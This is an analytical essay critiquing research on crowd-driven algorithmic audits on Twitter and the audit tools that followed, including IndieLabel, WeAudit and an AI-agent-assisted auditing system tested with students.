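Li and colleagues report how well people agreed on which tweets were relevant, but give no such figure for the roles, which are harder to judge. One of their examples of hypothesizing is a tweet claiming that the only biased algorithms are "those concocted by 'ethical AI' researchers". Li and colleagues read it as a theory that bias comes from the people who build algorithms. It could just as well be a jibe at people who complain about bias, which would make it contextualization. If trained coders often disagreed about tweets like this, a classifier that matched their final labels would only reproduce one debatable reading of them.

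The classifier's 88% accuracy is also an overall figure. At that rate, it would have mislabelled about 2,200 of the 17,984 tweets, and the paper does not report which roles it confused. These errors matter most for the rare roles. Only about seven Apple Card tweets and seven Portrait AI tweets were labelled as hypothesizing. If 1% of the remaining Apple Card tweets also belonged in that role, the true number would be about 31, more than four times as many.

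The hand-labelled tweets seem to have had a more even mix of roles than the full dataset, although the team describes them as a random sample. The reported accuracy of 88% and kappa of 0.849 together imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 20% of the test tweets, as it would if the five roles were equally common. With the unequal mix in the full dataset, that figure would be about 31%. The classifier's accuracy on the full dataset may therefore be higher or lower than 88%.

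Even a very accurate classifier can distort results if its errors follow a pattern. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) tested Perspective, a program that detects toxic comments, on comments that people had also labelled. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the writer had disclosed their race or ethnicity. Its labels also produced a small negative relationship between likes and toxicity that the researchers could not detect with the human labels.

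Something similar could have happened with the roles. The same classifier labelled the tweets from all four cases, and many tweets name their case. If most of the training tweets containing "Apple Card" were amplification, the classifier could learn to treat those words as a sign of amplification, which would exaggerate the differences between cases. The team has published its hand-labelled tweets, so anyone could check whether the cases differ as much in that sample. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend also using such labels to correct the results statistically. Only one of the 48 studies they reviewed had done this.

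The team analysed only the text of the tweets. This is a serious limitation in the cropping case, where the picture was often the test itself. If a user posted a new test with the words "this is so bad", someone reading only the text would think the user was just reacting. Some of the 69% of cropping tweets labelled escalation may therefore have contained evidence.

Assigning each tweet only one role is also a problem, because many tweets do several things. One Apple Card customer alleged racial bias, reported that the bank had put their credit score 100 points too low, and linked to a news article. The tweet combines a hypothesis, testimony and amplification, but Li and colleagues count it only as evidence. They acknowledge that escalation can also serve as amplification.

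Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this restriction in *Move Fast and Mend Things*. They used a language model to sort 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI, and let each post have several labels. User frustration was the most common, at 45% of posts, partly because people who described some other harm were often frustrated as well. A one-label rule would have forced a choice between frustration and the other harm for each of those posts, which would have changed the totals a great deal, as it may have done for escalation in the cropping case.

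Rowe and colleagues also checked each feature the model extracted from the posts. For five of the six features, between 80% and 100% of the labels were correct. For the sixth, which recorded who was using the AI tool, only 67% were correct, and the human reviewers also agreed least on it. A single overall score would have hidden this weakness. Without similar figures for the five roles, readers can rely on the large contrasts in the table much more than on the small percentages.

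### A division of labour between tweets

A division of labour usually means that different people do different parts of a job. Li and colleagues assigned roles to tweets, and did not report whether individual users kept to one role. The 86% to 94% of participants who posted only once could have at most one role, whether or not they would have been willing to do anything else.

The variety of roles also doesn't mean that people were coordinating their work. Shen and colleagues point out that an audit can involve many users without being collective. On Booking.com, for example, guests tested the same rating system but had little means of talking to one another. People on Twitter could talk, but the median conversation in all four cases consisted of one tweet. People did work together in the back-and-forth over Obama and McConnell, but there is little sign that this was typical.

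The 2023 analysis did not follow roles from one person to another, though later work sometimes credits it with doing so. For example, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, cite it, along with a study of an audit tool, for identifying the roles in an audit "and how they pass between people".

Comparing the tweets of the about 1,250 participants who posted more than once would show whether they specialised or switched between roles. It would also test the team's claim that experts steered the audits by contributing hypotheses, context and data. The team identified the experts among the top accounts but did not report which roles their tweets played.

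## What the study advises, and the audit tools that followed

### What counts as success

Conventional auditors judge a system against set criteria, then report findings and recommendations, but the people in the four Twitter audits did neither. Li and colleagues found no evidence that those who posted the first tweets expected anyone to collect data or test rival explanations, and sometimes nobody had a clear outcome in mind. The team still considers three of the four audits successful because they led to "a significant intervention", and it proposes several other ways to judge the audits.

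One measure of an audit's success comes from the ethicist Carol Gilligan, who distinguished an ethics of justice, concerned with general standards, from an ethics of care, concerned with relationships and responsibilities. Under an ethics of care, an audit can succeed by letting people express what they feel and respond to one another, even if it produces no general rule or solution. Li and colleagues also describe the audits as everyday resistance, small, incidental acts that contest power without an organised movement. By this standard, an audit is better if people can come and go, and contribute as much as their time, internet access or childcare allows. A further measure is whether the audit creates small "counterpublics", the philosopher Nancy Fraser's term for communities in which members of marginalised groups form their own views. The last measure is whether the audit makes more people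 aware of a problem.

The median conversation in each of the four audits was a single tweet, so there is little evidence that they created communities. A more serious objection is that an audit could meet all of these standards even if its accusation were false. Members of a crowd that wrongly accused a bank of sexism could still support one another, resist a powerful company and raise awareness. Li and colleagues count the Apple Card audit, for example, as a success because New York's regulator investigated, although the regulator found no unlawful discrimination.

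The team does not answer this objection directly. It argues that user-driven audits have different aims from conventional ones, and it doubts the regulator's finding. It accepts that some claims need many comparisons before anyone can draw a conclusion, so it does care whether accusations are true, but its criteria for success don't include accuracy. An accusation can deserve an investigation and still be wrong, so whether an audit got a complaint examined and whether the complaint was correct are separate questions.

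False or exaggerated accusations can also do harm. Li and colleagues give the example of software that describes people in pictures to users with visual disabilities. Those users saw many benefits but worried about errors and bias, and the company decided not to release the software, probably for fear of bad publicity. Removing a feature ends the harm it does, but also takes it away from people who would accept some errors in return for its help.

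### Advice for building audit tools

Much of the team's advice addresses the scattering of discussions on Twitter. Each case contained at least several hundred conversations, so a user could post evidence of a bias without knowing that someone else had posted the same thing a day earlier. Hashtags help only if everyone chooses the same one. Li and colleagues therefore recommend putting the hypotheses, the evidence for and against each one, and the related discussion in a single place.

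Thousands of posts in one place would be hard to read, so the researchers also want users to be able to pick out the evidence and see many examples side by side. This would make patterns easier to spot, but some could be misleading. If people mainly posted the crops that looked unfair, their examples could suggest a far bigger gap than the modest one in Twitter's own large test. An audit tool would also need to record tests where the crop looked fair, which people have little reason to post.

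The team also wants to keep quick contributions easy, since most people will make only one. It suggests giving experts and influencers incentives, such as bounties and feedback on what their work achieved, and ways to communicate with everyone else and guide the effort. This advice follows from the team's belief that influencers are probably essential, but the four cases do not establish that. Guidance could also backfire, because ordinary users are valuable partly for looking where experts would not, and they may stop doing so if experts direct them.

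None of this helps if users cannot test the system. The people most affected by software for predictive policing, child welfare or housing assessment often have no access to it, and may not know it exists. Li and colleagues suggest tools that make hidden decisions visible, such as one that Eslami and others built earlier to show Facebook users which of their friends' posts the news feed had left out. They also want regulators to require companies to be more open, including about what happens after someone reports a bias.

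### A refused request and an open competition

The team itself tried to get data about the Apple Card and failed. In January 2022, it asked New York's Department of Financial Services for the records of the 400,000 applicants covered by the department's report, including their gender, race, income, credit scores and credit limits. The department refused in June, in a letter to Goldman Sachs's lawyer that it copied to Sara Kingsley.

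Li and colleagues write that the state had "lost the investigation files" and that the remaining records did not show applicants' gender. But in the letter they reprint, the department said it could not find a record containing all the requested data, which might mean that no single file had ever held everything. It had found a spreadsheet with some of the data but would not release it.

The department gave three reasons. It agreed with Goldman Sachs that competitors could use the data to work out how the bank made lending decisions. State banking law also made material from such investigations confidential, and the spreadsheet contained private details, including dates of birth. Li and colleagues write that the bank called university researchers "a grave competitive threat", but the department's summary of the bank's argument is about rival lenders.

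Better record-keeping would prevent lost files, but it would not give researchers access to data that the law allows a regulator to withhold. For that, they would need a change in the law or a way to examine the data confidentially.

Twitter took the opposite approach with its "bias bounty" in 2021. A bounty programme rewards outsiders for finding faults, usually security flaws. Twitter published its image-cropping code and invited people to assess it for bias in a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON. Entrants found several problems besides the racial bias that users had already noticed. Lam, Pan and colleagues note in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that some of the successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning.

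The competition shows that outsiders can find more when a company gives them access, but other companies may not do the same. Twitter had already cut back its use of the crop and had little to lose by publishing the code, whereas Goldman Sachs regarded its lending rules as a competitive asset.

### IndieLabel: half an hour instead of one tweet

Some tools let people run a systematic audit without programming. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) introduced one such tool, IndieLabel, in *End-User Audits* and tested it on Perspective, a program that scores comments for toxicity. Users begin by rating about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range of toxicity, with extra examples near the boundary between toxic and acceptable.

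IndieLabel then predicts how the user would rate thousands of other comments. It does this with collaborative filtering, which shopping sites use to guess what a customer will like from the choices of similar customers. IndieLabel compares the user with the people whose ratings trained Perspective. The tool shows the comments where Perspective's scores differ from the user's predicted ratings, and the user can choose a topic, read these comments and write a report for the developers. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), training the prediction model takes about 30 seconds, and auditing several topics takes about half an hour.

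Seventeen people without technical backgrounds tried it. They found problems that experts had already reported and some that had received less attention. For example, Perspective missed veiled hate and wrongly flagged slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed. The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others objected to any use.

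Li and colleagues contrast their findings with this approach, arguing that short, simple tweets can also play a vital part. But a tweet, which takes seconds and may attract attention, serves a different purpose from an IndieLabel report, which gives a developer a large set of comparisons to examine. Most of these comparisons use predicted opinions, so some of the disagreements will be prediction errors, and users need to read the comments before reporting a disagreement.

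A good report still needs someone to act on it. Michelle Lam, who led the work, told Stanford HAI that outsiders can run these audits without a company's cooperation, but that they are then "relying on public pressure to make the changes you want". A later public version of IndieLabel sends reports to a database of AI flaws, which makes the reports easier to find but doesn't oblige developers to respond.

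### WeAudit: reports for the people who build the system

Eslami's group turned to audits that companies might act on directly. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 practitioners from nine technology companies about user-engaged audits, which a company or research team organises and ordinary users help carry out. The practitioners wanted users to find problems their teams had missed. They also wanted evidence from users to help them argue for fairness work inside their companies.

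They had trouble recruiting people with the right experience, and guiding them without passing on the team's own blind spots. Combining the results was also difficult. Most users may not notice a harm that affects a small group, so a majority vote can hide the bias the audit is meant to find. Companies also had reasons for caution, including bad publicity, legal risk and the cost of protecting groups that bring in little profit.

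In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a tool with these problems in mind. It is for auditing programs that generate pictures from text, and it divides the work into six activities. Users explore possible prompts, inspect the resulting pictures, reflect on what might be harmful, report their findings, discuss them with others and verify them. They can repeat these activities as they learn more.

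In a three-week study of WeAudit, 45 users produced 164 reports. Only 17 of them wrote comments, 62 in total, but the rest could still learn from other users because WeAudit provided worked examples and let them see what others had explored. On Twitter, users had to come across the right thread to find earlier tests.

These figures do not show that a better tool would turn people who tweet once into regular auditors. The 45 users had agreed to take part in a study, whereas most people on Twitter had reacted to something they saw. The researchers also interviewed practitioners, who found the reports useful and were interested in using them in their regular evaluations. Their response is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a company fixing a product because of a report.

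The Block Center for Technology and Society's *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems*, based on a conversation with Eslami, argues for involving ordinary users. People now use AI for tasks as varied as writing bedtime stories and making slide decks, too many for a small group of experts to test. Ordinary users may know little about algorithms, but they are experts in their own uses of them. Eslami's team is considering bounties for people without technical training, partly because relying on volunteers risks exploiting unpaid labour.

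Paying users for each harm they report would reward exaggeration, so somebody would have to check the reports. Payment may also affect who takes part. Dai (2026) notes in *Who is the public?* that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that participants at a workshop on public feedback were unsure how this affects who signs up. Dai also describes a trade-off between observing people's natural use of a system and controlling what they do. WeAudit gave users a set task and got more orderly reports than the Twitter audits, which were natural but messy.

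### Sharing the work with AI agents

In September 2026, Park and colleagues, including Eslami and three researchers at eBay, described a system that divides audit work between people and AI agents. They cite the 2023 Twitter study and WeAudit as sources for this division, but the activities mostly come from WeAudit.

| Activity | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Explore what to test | AI suggests, the auditor chooses |
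| Inspect the replies | The auditor |
| Reflect on possible failures | AI flags them, the auditor confirms or dismisses them |
| Report the findings | AI drafts, the auditor edits and submits |
| Synthesize many reports | AI |
| Review which findings matter | Practitioners responsible for the audited system |

The system leaves out two of WeAudit's activities, discussion and verification. In WeAudit, users got help from other users, but here each auditor gets it from AI agents.

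Park and colleagues tested the system with 71 students, most of whom had never done this kind of testing. Each student spent 12 minutes looking for failures in an AI shopping assistant with the agents' help and 12 minutes without it. About half started with the agents, and the rest started alone. The average success rate was 4.0% of attempts without help and 14.2% with it. The students counted 11 successes in 248 unaided attempts and 51 in 310 aided ones.

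Thirty students did better with the agents' help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no successes either way. Individual students tried a wider range of approaches with the agents, but the group as a whole had enough auditors to cover every type of approach even without them.

The students judged whether an attempt had succeeded, and in the aided condition an AI agent pointed out possible failures to them. Some of the increase may therefore come from students being more willing to call something a failure. Students counted 12.9% of the attempts they wrote themselves in the aided condition as successful, compared with 4.4% when they had no help, which fits this explanation. They may have learned from the AI's suggestions, as some reported, or the AI's assessments may have changed their standards. Park and colleagues recommend having experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition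 they came from.

The agent that looked for failures flagged 275 of the 310 aided attempts. The students chose the same category of failure as the agent in 264 of these, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that students often accepted its assessment. But the students counted only 51 attempts as successful, so at least 224 of the flagged attempts did not count as successes. It is hard to see why students would agree with the agent about the kind of failure in nearly every flagged attempt but so rarely conclude that they had found one. Either the category labels did not mean that a failure had occurred, or students kept the agent's label while disagreeing that there was a failure.

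The reports give clearer evidence that students relied on the AI. Students had an AI draft available for 160 reports and submitted 150 of them without edits. The median report had 52 words with AI help and 16 without, but much of the extra text came from the AI. One student admitted that with AI help "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". An unedited draft may be accurate, and 12 minutes left students little time to rewrite. Still, a company that reads these reports to learn what users think could mostly be reading an AI agent's output.

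Both the agents and the shopping assistant ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, so they may have shared blind spots. Four practitioners who tried a revised version of the system had a similar concern, and wanted to know how varied and up to date the agents' suggestions were. They also wanted to repeat a successful test after a fix to see whether the problem was gone. The system's dashboard already shows unsuccessful attempts beside successful ones, which addresses a weakness of the Twitter audits, where nobody could tell how many tests had found nothing.

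### The roles these tools leave out

These tools mainly support two of the five roles in the Twitter study, hypothesizing and evidence collection. IndieLabel helps users test a hunch against thousands of comments, and Park and colleagues' agents suggest what to try next. All three tools also support some contextualization, since users can explain why an output is harmful, and WeAudit lets others respond.

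The tools offer very little support for amplification and escalation. WeAudit makes findings visible to other auditors, but that is very different from tagging a journalist or making a subject trend. None of the tools seems designed to spread outrage. Yet Li and colleagues considered amplification and escalation "especially critical" for getting a response, and advised designers to support emotional expression and community building as well as testing.

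The change makes sense because a company that has asked for reports does not need a public outcry to make it read them, and angry posts would make the evidence harder to find. But the company also decides which reports matter and whether to fix anything. If it ignores a report, users who reported only to the company can't put pressure on it as they could on Twitter. These tools therefore depend on the company's goodwill unless users can also publish what they find.

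### When every user gets a different system

Personalised AI, which adapts to each user over time, may make collective audits harder. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that existing audits can miss harms that develop over several conversations. Many auditors test a system with no memory of earlier exchanges, and measure harm across broad groups such as race or gender. But two people in the same group may interpret the same reply differently, and one person's view may change. Someone might at first welcome food suggestions based on their culture, then later see them as stereotyping.

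The Twitter cropping audit worked partly because everyone who uploaded the same picture got the same crop, so users could check one another's results. With a personalised chatbot, a second user might type the same words and get a harmless reply, but that wouldn't prove the first user wrong. An auditor would need to know what the chatbot had stored about each of them, and people may not want to share that.

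Cha argues that learning each user's preferences would not necessarily solve the problem. People whose views differ from the system's defaults, often members of marginalised groups, would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves. Cha also notes that tools such as WeAudit mainly produce findings for developers, so the users who do the work may not benefit from it. Cha proposes letting people flag a harmful reply during a conversation and choose whether to adopt descriptions of harm that others have written. Their feedback would shape the system's later replies to them.

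Cha's position paper includes no experiment to show how often current audits miss such harms. Its case for testing systems with memory is persuasive, because a test without memory cannot detect a problem that depends on memory. Its proposal to let each user define harm works well for adjusting that user's own chatbot, where nobody else has to agree. It works less well for a public accusation against a company, because other people need some way to check the claim.
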